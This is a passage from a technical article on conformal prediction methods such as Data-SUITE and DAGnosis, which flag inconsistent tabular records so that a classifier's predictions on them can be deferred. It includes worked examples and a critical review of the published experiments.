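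The number eight comes from a counting argument. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a sorted list of all ten errors. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) proves the general version. With *n* calibration records and an accepted error rate α, the margin is the *k*-th smallest calibration error, where

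*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The interval then contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. This is the interval guarantee, and it holds for any predictor, because a poor predictor makes large calibration errors and therefore gets wide intervals. It requires exchangeable data, which means that shuffling the records would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single population meet this condition. The hospital also has to keep the calibration patients out of the training data, because predictors usually make smaller errors on records they were trained on.

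Nine patients are too few for an error rate as strict as α = 5%. At that rate, *k* is 9.5 rounded up to 10, but there are only nine errors. The only interval that guarantees this rate is infinitely wide, so it never flags anything. A finite interval needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration records, which is 19 at 5%.

In this simple version, every patient gets the same margin of 9 kg, even if weight is much easier to predict for some patients than for others. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start from an estimated range instead of a single guess. They train one model to estimate a low quantile of the value and another to estimate a high one. To learn the 5% quantile, for example, the training penalises each kilogram of overestimation 19 times as heavily as a kilogram of underestimation. If the models estimate a range from *lo* to *hi* for a calibration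 record with true value *y*, its score is

*E* = max(*lo* − *y*, *y* − *hi*)

The score is positive if the value lies outside the range and negative if it lies inside. The method takes the *k*-th smallest score and moves both ends of every new range outwards by that amount. If the estimated ranges were too wide, this score is negative and the ranges shrink. Romano and colleagues compared fixed-length and adaptive intervals at a 10% error rate on simulated data with uneven noise. Both contained the true value about 91% of the time, but the fixed intervals had a length of 2.91 and the adaptive ones averaged 1.99. Narrower intervals let the method flag more implausible values at the same false-flag rate.

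### How Data-SUITE builds its intervals

Data-SUITE first generates artificial records that resemble the training data. It uses a copula, a function that describes the dependence between features separately from each feature's own distribution. A vine copula builds this description from pairs of features. With *d* features there are *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairs, or 28 for the eight columns of the prostate cancer data. For each pair, the program picks the best-fitting of four standard families. It then draws as many artificial records as there are real ones and adds them to the training set. Seedat and colleagues point out that an organisation that cannot share its records could share the copula instead.

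Data-SUITE next compresses the records with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA replaces the features with weighted sums of them that preserve as much of the variation between records as possible. Data-SUITE keeps half as many sums as there were features.

For each feature, a decision tree then predicts the original value from the compressed record, and a further model predicts how large the tree's error will be. Call this expected error σ. Data-SUITE divides each calibration error by its σ and takes the *k*-th smallest ratio, ε, with α set at 5%. The interval is

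prediction ± ε · σ

Suppose ε is 1.8 and the tree predicts a PSA of 10 for two patients. The first resembles many training patients and has a σ of 2, so the interval runs from 6.4 to 13.6. The second resembles few of them and has a σ of 6, so the interval runs from 0 to 20.8, because PSA cannot be negative. A recorded PSA of 16 would fall outside the first patient's interval but inside the second's.

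Data-SUITE calls a record inconsistent if more than half of its features fall outside their intervals. It also computes an uncertainty score by dividing the width of each feature's interval by that feature's full range and averaging the results over all features. PSA values range from 0 to 98, so the two patients' intervals have relative widths of 0.07 and 0.21.

A record from a poorly represented group may have a high uncertainty score without being flagged as inconsistent, because wide intervals exclude very few values. A team that used only the inconsistency flag would keep that record.

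The copula weakens the interval guarantee somewhat. Data-SUITE draws its calibration set from the enlarged training set, so some calibration records are artificial. The artificial records are exchangeable with real test records only if the copula has reproduced the real distribution, which no fitted copula does exactly. DAGnosis avoids this by using only real records.

### What compression does to an odd value

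Huynh and colleagues object to the compression step because each weighted sum can include the feature that the tree is supposed to predict. An odd value in that feature therefore shifts the compressed record, which moves the prediction towards the odd value.

For example, suppose two positively correlated features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. PCA compresses them to a single number proportional to their sum, and the best linear prediction of either feature from that number is (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2. If a record has *x*₁ = 4, far outside the usual range, and *x*₂ = 0, exactly average, the prediction for both features is 2. The unusual feature therefore has an error of 2 instead of 4, and the ordinary feature also has an error of 2.

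This is inconclusive because the leak also makes errors on ordinary records smaller, and calibration then narrows the intervals. A fair comparison divides each error by its typical size. With correlation *r*, the typical error is √((1 − *r*)/2) when predicting from the compressed record and √(1 − *r*²) when predicting each feature from the other.

| Correlation | Prediction made from | Error on *x*₁ (odd) | Error on *x*₂ (ordinary) |
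|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | compressed record | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.9 | the other feature | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | compressed record | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | the other feature | 4.0 | 0.4 |

The table gives each error as a multiple of the typical error. When the features are closely related, compression does almost no harm, and either method would flag both values. When they are nearly unrelated, compression makes the odd value stand out less and the ordinary one look equally odd. This fits a small test in which Huynh and colleagues corrupted one of four features and Data-SUITE flagged nearly all four on average.

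Compression also discards information. All the trees in Data-SUITE receive the same few sums, which PCA selects for how much variation they preserve rather than how well they predict a particular feature. Suppose a table has six standardised columns, of which only two are related. With three sums, one combines the related pair and the other two represent unrelated columns, which cannot help to predict anything except themselves. In the worst case, one sum consists of a single column. The tree for that column then receives the value it is meant to check, so its prediction will agree with almost any value inside the training range.

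One remedy is to predict each column from all the others. *From Data Imputation to Data Cleaning* (Jäger and Bießmann, 2024) does this with a method called Conformal Data Cleaning, which replaces a suspicious value with the predicted one instead of deferring the record. For a column of categories, the method returns a set of plausible categories. A set suits a column such as country of birth better than an interval does, because an interval between two numerical country codes has no natural meaning.

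Using all the other columns prevents the leak, but it still gives each predictor many irrelevant inputs. With limited training data, a predictor can fit chance patterns in these inputs. DAGnosis therefore selects a separate set of inputs for each feature.

### Markov boundaries and the steps of DAGnosis

DAGnosis makes this selection with a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Each feature is a point in the graph, an arrow from one point to another represents direct dependence, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Take a hospital that sets the dose of a drug by the patient's weight and kidney function. If height influences weight and age influences kidney function, the graph is

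height → weight → dose ← kidney function ← age

A set *S* of features is a Markov blanket of another feature *X* if, once the values in *S* are known, *X* is independent of all the remaining features, so they don't help predict it. Huynh and colleagues call a blanket from which nothing can be removed a Markov boundary. Many other authors call this smallest set the Markov blanket. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) also does so, and describes how to find the set in a graph. It consists of the feature's parents (the points with arrows into it), its children (the points its own arrows lead to), and the other parents of its children.

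The other parents are included because they can help to predict a feature once the value of the shared child is known. In the example, kidney function alone does not help to predict weight. But among patients who receive the same dose, those with better kidneys tend to be lighter, since a heavier patient with equally good kidneys would receive a higher dose. The Markov boundary of weight is therefore height, dose and kidney function. Age is left out because it adds nothing once these three are known.

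DAGnosis then works as follows:

1. Obtain a graph, either from experts or with an algorithm that learns one from the training data.
2. Set aside part of the training data for calibration. Huynh and colleagues used 20%.
3. For each feature, train a model for a low quantile and another for a high quantile, using only the columns in that feature's Markov boundary as inputs.
4. Compute the calibration scores of Romano and colleagues for each feature, and adjust its intervals by the *k*-th smallest score.
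5. Flag a test record if any of its features falls outside its interval.

Learning the graph takes some judgement. For the census data, Huynh and colleagues used the PC algorithm, which removes the link between two features when a statistical test finds them independent given some of the others. They grouped the continuous columns into bins, ran the tests at a 1% significance level, and sorted the features into three tiers to rule out certain arrows. Age, sex, race and native country formed one tier, and education and marital status another. The arrows do not have to show true causes, because graphs that imply the same independencies give every feature the same boundary, even if some arrows point the other way.

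Reading the boundary from the graph also depends on an assumption called faithfulness, which is that the data contain no independencies beyond those the graph implies. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) states this assumption as a condition for the boundary to be unique. Faithfulness fails if, for example, a drug raises blood pressure directly and lowers it by an equal amount through a second route. The drug and blood pressure then look unrelated in the data, and the algorithm may drop the link between them.

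A feature with no links has an empty boundary, so its interval is the same for every record and the check becomes an ordinary range check on the column. *LogDP* (2021), an earlier system for finding anomalies in computer logs, also predicts each type of event from its Markov blanket. For events that do not depend on any others, it adds a separate check based on similarity to past data. Many log messages appear only when something goes wrong, and a method that looked only at dependencies would miss them.

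### Allowing for many features

A rule that flags a record for any single odd value needs very wide intervals, because every feature adds another chance of a false flag. With 14 independent features and a 5% error rate for each, 51% of consistent records would have at least one value outside its interval. With a 10% error rate, 77% would.

DAGnosis uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-flag rate equally between the features. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If α₀ is the allowed rate for the whole record, each of the *d* features can therefore use

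α = α₀ / *d*

and the false-flag rate stays at or below α₀, however the features are related. With 14 features and an allowed rate of 10%, α is 0.1/14, or about 0.71%. The smallest usable calibration set then has 1/α − 1 = 140 − 1 = 139 records. With 200 features, α is 0.05% and the minimum is 1,999 records.

The actual rate may be well below 10%. If the 14 features were independent and each missed exactly 0.71% of the time, DAGnosis would flag about 9.5% of consistent records. If all the misses occurred in the same records, it would flag only 0.71%.

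Data-SUITE needs no such correction because it flags a record only when more than half of its features fall outside their intervals. With 14 features at 5% each, a consistent record has at most 0.7 values outside on average. A flag requires at least eight, so the false-flag rate is at most 0.7/8, or 8.75%. If the features were independent, it would be less than one in ten million. However, Data-SUITE misses a single impossible value unless that value also pushes at least seven other features outside their intervals.

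A calibration set of the minimum size is a poor choice because one typing error can disable the check on a feature. With exactly 139 records and 14 features, *k* is 139, so the largest calibration score sets the margin. If somebody entered a dose of 8,000 mg instead of 800 mg for a calibration patient, the interval for dose would widen by thousands of milligrams for every patient. With 279 records, the second-largest score sets the margin, so a single such error does little harm. In one experiment with 20 features and 1,000 training records, Huynh and colleagues set aside 20% for calibration, which gave them 200 records, one more than the minimum.

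Small calibration sets also make the achieved error rate unpredictable. The interval guarantee averages over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn, but the team has only one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, for independent records, the rate at which intervals contain the true value follows at worst a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance

α(1 − α) / (*n* + 2)

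For one feature with 139 calibration records and an α of 0.71%, the share of consistent values that the interval misses has a standard deviation of 0.71 percentage points across calibration sets. About 6% of such sets would produce intervals that miss more than 2% of consistent values, nearly three times the target. With 1,399 records, the standard deviation falls to about 0.22 points.

Records used for calibration can't be used for training, and a predictor trained on less data has wider intervals. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies this trade-off between interval length and the accuracy of the guarantee. In a table with many columns and few rows, both the training and calibration sets may be too small. Quantile models also perform poorly when α is very small. If a team splits an α of 0.71% equally between the two ends, the lower model has to estimate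 the 0.36% quantile, and only about three values in a training set of 800 records lie below it.

### One record worked by hand

The dosing example has five features, so an allowed false-flag rate of 10% gives each feature an α of 2%, which needs at least 49 calibration records. The hospital has exactly 49, so *k* = 50 × 0.98 = 49, and the margin for each feature is its largest calibration score.

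The largest score for dose came from a patient who received 735 mg. The two quantile models estimated a range of 600 to 700 mg for that patient, so the score was max(600 − 735, 735 − 700) = 35. The margin for dose is therefore 35 mg.

In an example with invented figures, a new record describes a patient aged 52, with a height of 180 cm, a weight of 80 kg, a kidney filtration rate of 95 ml per minute and a dose of 600 mg. The quantile models use the weight and filtration rate to estimate a dose between 740 and 860 mg. DAGnosis widens this range by 35 mg at each end, to 705 to 895 mg. The recorded dose is outside this interval, so DAGnosis flags the record. The other four checks work the same way.

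| Feature | Predicted from | Estimated range | Margin | Interval | Recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | kidney function | 22–71 | 4 | 18–75 | 52 | inside |
| Kidney function | age, dose, weight | 48–90 | 7 | 41–97 | 95 | inside |
| Height | weight | 162–191 | 3 | 159–194 | 180 | inside |
| Weight | height, dose, kidney function | 55–72 | 4 | 51–76 | 80 | outside |
| Dose | weight, kidney function | 740–860 | 35 | 705–895 | 600 | outside |

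Weight also falls outside its interval, although 80 kg is ordinary for a man of 180 cm, because the low dose is one of the inputs used to predict weight and pulls the estimate down. The flags show that weight and dose are inconsistent, but not which is wrong. A reviewer would have to check the patient or the prescription to find out.

Under Data-SUITE's rule, a system using the same intervals would keep the record, because only two of its five features fall outside them. But a dose that is a quarter too low may be the kind of error the hospital wants to find.

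### Limits of the interval guarantee

The guarantee limits how often the system flags consistent records. It does not ensure that the system catches inconsistent ones, since infinitely wide intervals would satisfy it. It also does not limit the classifier's errors. If 1,000 consistent records arrive and the allowed rate is 10%, DAGnosis will flag at most 100 of them on average, but the classifier could still mislabel all the others.

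The guarantee is also marginal, meaning it holds only on average over the population. Suppose 90% of the patients are men, and the intervals for some feature contain the recorded value for 98% of the men and 68% of the women. The overall rate is the promised 95%, but the system wrongly flags 2% of the men and 32% of the women. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that an exact guarantee for every kind of record is impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

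They suggest that a team instead measure the unevenness by training a second model to predict, from the inputs, whether the true value will fall inside the interval. If the guarantee held equally for all records, no model could do better than always predicting a probability of 1 − α, so a model that does better on new data shows that some group has too many or too few misses. In one of their examples, a standard conformal method's coverage rate differed from its target by an estimated 7.6 percentage points on average. This test suits feature checks particularly well because the true value is the entry in the record, so a team can run it on held-out records without labels.

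Deployed data often break the assumption of exchangeability. A method that flags inconsistent records partly relies on this, because it detects them by how they differ from the calibration set. But the false-flag rate can also rise, because a wrong value is also an input to the checks on other values in its row. In *CURED*, Chandler, Jäger and colleagues (2026) tested Conformal Data Cleaning on tables with artificially added errors, at a setting that should flag at most 0.1% of correct values. The method found about 65% of the errors and flagged 0.65% to 0.70% of the correct values, roughly seven times the intended maximum. Corrupted values elsewhere in the same row probably explain much of the difference.

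Mistakes in the learned graph mainly affect how many inconsistent records DAGnosis catches. A missing link widens the intervals, so DAGnosis misses more records, but the limit on false flags still holds because conformal prediction works with any predictor. Huynh and colleagues found that DAGnosis still detected more inconsistent records than Data-SUITE when they altered the graph. The limit strictly requires learning the graph without the calibration records. Huynh and colleagues learned the census graph from the whole training set, so the limit is only approximate in that experiment, though the effect is probably small.

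### Errors that leave no trace in the features

Even a perfect check of the features would miss some of the classifier's errors. The probability of a record with features *x* and label *y* can be split into two parts:

p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) · p(*y* | *x*)

Data-SUITE and DAGnosis learn only p(*x*), the distribution of the features. If p(*y* | *x*) changes and p(*x*) does not, they flag the same share of records as before, even if the classifier has become useless. The pandemic, for example, changed p(*y* | *x*) by changing what a cough meant.

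Wrong labels in the training set cause a similar problem. Suppose a registry recorded some surviving patients as dead. A classifier trained on those records may predict death for similar patients who will survive. These new patients' ages, PSA values and treatments are correct, so every feature falls inside its interval. Seedat and colleagues treat label noise as a separate problem, and Jäger and Bießmann also restrict their method to errors in the inputs. To find either kind of error, a team needs trustworthy labels for a sample of recent records, including some that passed the feature check.

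## What happened when predictions on inconsistent records were deferred

Data-SUITE and DAGnosis flag records without using labels, so only experiments can show whether a classifier does worse on those records. Seedat and colleagues (2022) compared accuracy on the records that Data-SUITE rated most and least trustworthy. Huynh and colleagues (2024) deferred the flagged records and measured accuracy on the rest.

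### Noise added to synthetic records

Seedat and colleagues first generated 1,000 training and 1,000 test records with three correlated numerical features, and added random noise to some of the test records. A linear regression trained on the clean training records predicted the third feature from the other two. Data-SUITE ranked the test records by the width of the intervals for those two features, without using the regression. The table gives the regression's mean squared error on different groups of records.

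| Share of test records with noise | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean records, for comparison | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| All test records | 0.222 | 0.513 | 0.889 |
| 100 most certain, by Data-SUITE | 0.069 | 0.122 | 0.197 |
| 100 most certain, by the best rival using feature intervals | 0.112 | 0.153 | 0.296 |
| 100 most certain, by the best rival using uncertainty about the prediction | 0.143 | 0.220 | 0.584 |
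| Records that Data-SUITE called inconsistent | 0.595 | 1.608 | 2.322 |

With noise in a tenth of the records, the regression did about as well on the 100 most certain records as on clean data. This test is fairly easy, because even a random 100 of the 1,000 records would include only about ten noisy ones. With noise in half the records, the error on the chosen 100 was almost three times the error on clean data, but less than a quarter of the error on the whole test set. This suggests that about eight of the 100 were noisy, assuming their errors were typical of noisy records.

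The regression did much worse on the inconsistent records than on the test set as a whole. The difference was smallest in absolute terms when few records had noise, probably because more of the flagged records were then clean.

Seedat and colleagues also used each of five standard uncertainty methods to build intervals for the features and, separately, for the regression's target. They conclude that the feature intervals do better. This holds in 16 of their 20 comparisons, and the exceptions come from three of the five methods. The design favours feature checks, because the researchers added the noise directly to the regression's inputs rather than to columns it barely uses.

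In support of DAGnosis, Huynh and colleagues argue that Data-SUITE loses information when it compresses each record, but one result seems to conflict with this. When Seedat and colleagues built conformal intervals on the raw features instead of the compressed records, the error on the 100 most certain records rose from 0.069 to 0.125 with 10% noise, and from 0.197 to 0.846 with 50% noise. The results probably disagree because compression does little harm when features are closely related. Every pair of features in this test has a correlation of at least 0.57 in absolute value, while most features in the DAGnosis experiments are unrelated.

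### Cancer, census and electricity records

On their real datasets, Seedat and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and ranked the test records by interval width. They compared methods by Mean Performance Improvement (MPI), which is accuracy on the most certain records minus accuracy on the least certain, averaged over group sizes.

| Method | British cancer patients | Adult income | Electricity |
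|---|---|---|---|
| Data-SUITE | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.08 | −0.15 | −0.005 |
| Conformal prediction on raw features | 0.05 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Gaussian process | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.01 | −0.16 | 0.15 |
| Quantile regression | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.088 | −0.06 | −0.17 |

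The last row uses a standard measure of the distance between two datasets. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much its predictions vary.

Data-SUITE came first on all three datasets, but its lead varied a lot and was clearest on the electricity data. On the cancer data it scored 0.11 ± 0.015 and the Bayesian network scored 0.08 ± 0.02, so their ranges overlap. On Adult, the Gaussian process came close, but it took 15 minutes on a laptop, compared with one minute for Data-SUITE.

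A score of −0.16 means that the classifier was on average 16 percentage points less accurate on the records that Monte Carlo dropout ranked most certain than on those it ranked most uncertain. A team that deferred the uncertain records would generally have sent its reviewers the easier cases and left the harder ones to the classifier. Reversing a ranking only changes the sign of its MPI, so deferring the records ranked most certain would have scored 0.16, which is better than quantile regression. Four of the six uncertainty baselines had negative scores on Adult, but two of these were close to zero (−0.03 ± 0.02 and −0.07 ± 0.07).

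Negative scores are possible because a record can have features that are hard to predict and a label that is easy to predict. Adult, the American census table from 1994, is an example. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reports that its $50,000 threshold was at about the 89th percentile of women's incomes, so a woman's label is nearly always "no". A standard logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% on black people and 92.7% on women. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) found the same pattern for a random forest, whose predicted probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.13 for men and 0.06 for women.

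About a third of the people in Adult are women, so these figures imply an accuracy of about 81% on men. On an ordinary random split, deferring every woman would therefore lower the logistic regression's accuracy from 85% to 81%.

The typical record that Data-SUITE trusted least was an older, married, black woman, and deferring such records would have helped. An MPI of 0.64 requires the classifier to mislabel at least about a third of the records, so either the split must have been much harder than a random one or the random forest must have been unusually poor. Seedat and colleagues describe the split only as balanced, with 15,378 training and 14,784 test records, and say that they wanted to highlight the dataset's known link between sex and income. The score of 0.64 is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with an ordinary census sample.

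In the cancer experiment, deferring the less certain 1,000 of the 2,000 British patients would raise accuracy by 5.5 points if the two halves of Data-SUITE's ranking differ in accuracy by the average amount. But Seedat and colleagues selected patients so that half of those in each dataset had died, whereas 94% of the patients in the full American dataset survived. A hospital would see a much smaller share of patients die, so its accuracy on both kept and deferred patients could be quite different.

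In the electricity data, the test records come later in time than the training records. The columns appear to include the date. If so, a check could find the later records from that column alone. A rule that deferred every record after a certain date would have been a useful baseline.

Data-SUITE still had the highest MPI when Seedat and colleagues repeated the comparison with a neural network, boosted trees and a method designed to resist outliers. This is good evidence for their claim that a team can compute the flags once and use them with different classifiers. However, none of the baselines is the random forest's confidence in its predicted label, which most teams would try first.

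### Finding corrupted records with a graph

Huynh and colleagues first ran a test in which they knew which records were inconsistent. They generated tables with 20 features from random graphs and trained on 1,000 records. They then changed how two features depended on the others and generated 10,000 corrupted records. They mixed these with 10,000 clean records and tested how well each method identified the corrupted ones.

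They scored the methods by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that are corrupted) with recall (the share of corrupted records that are flagged):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 scores for datasets in which small neural networks generated the features, which makes the relationships between them nonlinear. More links mean more of the features depend directly on each other.

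| Links in the graph | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGnosis, graph learned from the data | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| DAGnosis, true graph | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Each feature predicted from all the others | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Data-SUITE | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

With ten links, DAGnosis caught 95% of the corrupted records with a precision of 0.91, and Data-SUITE caught 67% with a precision of 0.88. These figures imply that DAGnosis flagged about 940 of the 10,000 clean records by mistake and Data-SUITE about 910, both just under the allowed rate of 10%. Because their false-flag rates were almost the same, this is the fairest comparison of the two methods in either study.

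This test used a modified version of Data-SUITE, with the same quantile intervals and Bonferroni correction as DAGnosis. Its false-flag rate shows that one odd value was enough to flag a record. The original rule, which requires more than half of the features to be odd, would have produced almost no false flags. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of each predictor's inputs, which is where the two methods differ.

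DAGnosis's lead over Data-SUITE was smaller under other conditions. With 40 links, they scored 0.84 ± 0.06 and 0.76 ± 0.11, and the ranges overlap. When the relationships were linear, DAGnosis led by only 0.02 to 0.04. Huynh and colleagues also varied the threshold and computed the AUROC for separating corrupted from clean records. With ten links, it was 0.95 for DAGnosis and 0.93 for Data-SUITE, so the large difference in F1 depends largely on the strict threshold. But a team with few reviewers would choose a strict threshold.

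Half of the test records were corrupted, which inflates every method's precision. If only 5% were corrupted, nearly two-thirds of DAGnosis's flags would be false.

Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong graph by making between 10 and 40 random changes to the true graph, which had 100 features and 50 links. DAGnosis had an F1 of 0.70 after 10 changes and 0.63 after 40, compared with 0.49 for Data-SUITE. With a graph learned from the data, it scored 0.79, higher than with any of the altered graphs. DAGnosis's lead after 40 changes is uncertain because the results come from only five graphs and the margins of error are wide (±0.1 for DAGnosis and ±0.23 for Data-SUITE). In a larger test with 200 features, DAGnosis scored 0.71 and Data-SUITE 0.48, but DAGnosis still missed 39% of the corrupted records.

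### The deferral test on Adult

Huynh and colleagues then tested whether deferral improves a classifier's accuracy, again on Adult. They split the men evenly between the training and test sets and put all the women with high incomes in the training set. They added women with low incomes to the test set, 1,000 at a time, up to 9,000.

The training data includes about 1,200 women, all of whom earn more than $50,000. None of the women in the test set do, so a random forest trained on this data is likely to mislabel many of them. Its accuracy falls as the number of women in the test set grows.

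DAGnosis does not use anyone's income, but it can still find many of these women because their other features differ from those of women in the training set. Huynh and colleagues give the example of a machine operator from Peru. DAGnosis predicted her country from six other columns, including her occupation, and flagged it. Every woman with that occupation in the training set came from the United States. The classifier had mislabelled her, and Data-SUITE did not flag her.

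After deferral, the classifier was more accurate on the kept records with DAGnosis than with Data-SUITE. But DAGnosis also flagged more records, and a method can raise accuracy on the kept records simply by deferring more. Huynh and colleagues respond that, with 5,000 women in the test set, both methods flagged a similar number of men, and the extra flags fell on women, whose records are inconsistent by design. This reasonably answers the objection that DAGnosis is simply less selective, but it does not show how accurate the classifier would have been if Data-SUITE had deferred as many records. Raising Data-SUITE's allowed false-flag rate until the two counts matched would have settled that question.

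The comparison with three outlier detectors for tabular data did match the counts. Isolation forest splits the data at random and flags records that take few splits to separate from the rest. COPOD flags records with values that are extreme for their columns, and SUOD combines several detectors.

| Method | Accuracy on the kept set | Share of its flags that DAGnosis also raised |
|---|---|---|
| DAGnosis | 0.701 | – |
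| Isolation forest | 0.689 | 38% |
| SUOD | 0.679 | 45% |
| COPOD | 0.654 | 35% |

DAGnosis has a substantial lead over COPOD, but it leads isolation forest by only 1.2 percentage points. Huynh and colleagues report margins of error over five runs for the comparison with Data-SUITE, but not for this one. If each method kept about 10,000 records, sampling alone would give each accuracy a 95% interval of roughly ±0.9 points. The difference between methods is more precise than this suggests because all the methods used the same test records, but variation between runs could add uncertainty. This table is therefore not enough to conclude that DAGnosis beats isolation forest.

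DAGnosis and isolation forest flagged mostly different people, yet accuracy on the people each kept was nearly the same. Each method probably found errors that the other missed, so a team might gain by combining them, though nobody has tested this on the Adult split.

The table also omits accuracy without deferral, so the size of the gain is unknown. For a rough estimate, suppose the test set has 5,000 women in addition to its roughly 11,000 men, and the classifier is right on 81% of the men, as on an ordinary split. If it mislabelled every woman, its accuracy before deferral would be about 56%, and DAGnosis would have raised it by 14 points. If it labelled a fifth of the women correctly, its accuracy before deferral would be about 62%, and the gain would be only 8 points.

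### A simpler rule for the same split

In this test set, the classifier is most likely to mislabel women. The obvious alternative is therefore to defer every prediction about a woman, which Huynh and colleagues did not try.

A rule that deferred every woman's record would keep only men, and accuracy would be about 81%, or 11 points higher than with DAGnosis. With 5,000 women in the test set, the rule would defer 31% of the records. The difference in accuracy is large, but the comparison is not exact, because DAGnosis may have flagged a different number of records and the figure for men comes from a logistic regression on another split. If the classifier is right on 81% of the men whom DAGnosis kept, then at least one in eight of the records DAGnosis kept belongs to a woman.

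A team could find this rule without knowing about the problem in advance. Counting incomes by sex in the training set would show that every woman in it had a high income, which is implausible for the population. The count takes one line of code, and a team should do it before training the classifier. It works here because the selection depends on a single column. If the training set had left out low earners among, say, married women in three occupations, a team would be much less likely to notice the problem from simple counts. Checking every feature could still catch some of the affected records, and DAGnosis would be most useful in this situation, which the experiment does not test.

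Organisations often have outcomes only for people they have already selected, and may have selected one group more strictly than another. The Adult split is an extreme version of this, because it removes one outcome completely for one group in training and the other outcome in testing. In most real datasets, the difference in accuracy between flagged and kept samples would be smaller, so deferral would improve accuracy less. Deferring predictions mostly for women also raises a question of fairness, which accuracy does not measure.

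Huynh and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a Taiwanese bank's credit card customer records, using 23 features to predict who will default on a payment. They divided the men equally, put the women who had defaulted in the training set, and gradually added women who had not defaulted to the test set. Accuracy on the kept set was again higher with DAGnosis than with Data-SUITE. In one example, DAGnosis flagged a customer's marital status as inconsistent with the rest of the record.

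The credit result shows that the Adult result was not limited to one dataset. But the credit split has the same structure, so deferring every woman would probably do well here too. A test on data with a naturally occurring shift, such as the American and British cancer patients, would have been more informative. Huynh and colleagues do not report accuracy on the kept records for such a case, so the evidence that DAGnosis improves a classifier through deferral comes from two artificial splits.

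### Later uses and an independent rival

Both methods come from the van der Schaar Lab, whose *data monitoring* page presents them as two approaches to one problem. The people who compared DAGnosis with Data-SUITE therefore knew how to run both, but one group also chose all the datasets, splits and baselines. No independent team appears to have repeated either set of experiments. Others could repeat most of the experiments, because the code for both methods is public and Seedat and colleagues provide scripts that rerun the Adult and electricity tests, but the British cancer records are private.

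CliMB is software in which a language model helps people without technical training build predictive models. It includes a tool that uses a version of Data-SUITE to list records with wide intervals, which the model may predict poorly. The tool advises the user to collect more records like them, but does not defer any predictions. *Towards Human-Guided, Data-Centric LLM Co-Pilots* (2025) describes a later version, CliMB-DC, which also concentrates on improving the data. If a team can still collect data, doing so may be a better use of the flags than deferral, because it could fix the cause of the errors.

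*Conformance Constraint Discovery* (2020), which predates both methods, provides the best independent evidence for checking features against each other. It looks for combinations of numerical columns that hardly vary in the training data, such as arrival time minus departure time minus duration in flight records, which is close to zero. It then scores new records by how badly they violate these constraints, again without labels or access to the model.

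The main experiment trained a linear regression on 5.4 million records of daytime flights to predict arrival delays. New daytime flights satisfied the constraints almost perfectly, and the mean absolute error on them was 18.9 minutes. Overnight flights violated the constraints because their arrival time is earlier than their departure time, as when a plane leaves at 11 p.m. and lands at 2 a.m. The error on these flights was 80.5 minutes. On a mixture of the two it was 38.6 minutes, which implies that about 32% of the flights in the mixture were overnight. Deferring all of those would have halved the error, with the model still answering 68% of the cases.

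Among 1,000 flights from the mixture that the study examined individually, the model made large errors on all those that strongly violated the constraints and on a few that did not. This is a closer link between flags and errors than either Data-SUITE or DAGnosis has shown on real records. But the shift is artificial here too, and a one-line rule would again have found it by deferring any flight whose arrival time is earlier than its departure time. Adding 24 hours to those arrival times would probably have removed most of the errors without any deferral.

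Flags may be less reliable when records come from a new hospital or customer. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, tested tabular foundation models, which predict from a set of labelled example rows without retraining. They wanted a detector to flag records of an unknown class but accept records of a known class from a new source, such as a new user or region. On six tasks, the AUROC of all eight detectors fell by 5 to 16 points when the known-class records came from new sources instead of familiar ones.

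In one dataset of hand gestures, the model's median confidence was 0.98 on known gestures from familiar sources, 0.51 on known gestures from new sources, and 0.76 on a gesture it had never seen. A confidence threshold would therefore have wrongly flagged the known gestures from new sources before the unknown gesture. Scores based on distance from the example rows detected the unknown gesture more easily but also flagged new sources.

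Wu and colleagues propose a remedy that a team could also try with feature checks. They remove all the records of some sources from the examples, score those records as if they were new, and use the results to learn what an ordinary record from a new source looks like. With this correction, their detector's AUROC was 7.4 points higher than that of the best-adjusted distance score on 14 tables. They measured how well it detects unknown classes, so the result does not show how much deferral would improve accuracy. A hospital with data from several sites could use the same procedure to test deferral directly, by leaving out one site at a time, training on the others, and comparing accuracy on flagged and kept patients at the omitted site.

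## Flagging by the classifier's confidence, by distance or by density

Data-SUITE and DAGnosis check tables in which each column has its own meaning. A photograph or a brain recording has thousands of values, and a single value means little without the others. For such inputs, teams usually compute a flagging score from the classifier's output, from the features inside the network, or from a separate model of the inputs. All three kinds of score also work on tables.

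### Four photographs to score

An invented network sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Its last hidden layer reduces each photograph to two features, *a* and *b*, and the final layer turns these into a raw output, or logit, for each label:

cat logit = *b* + *a*

dog logit = *b* − *a*

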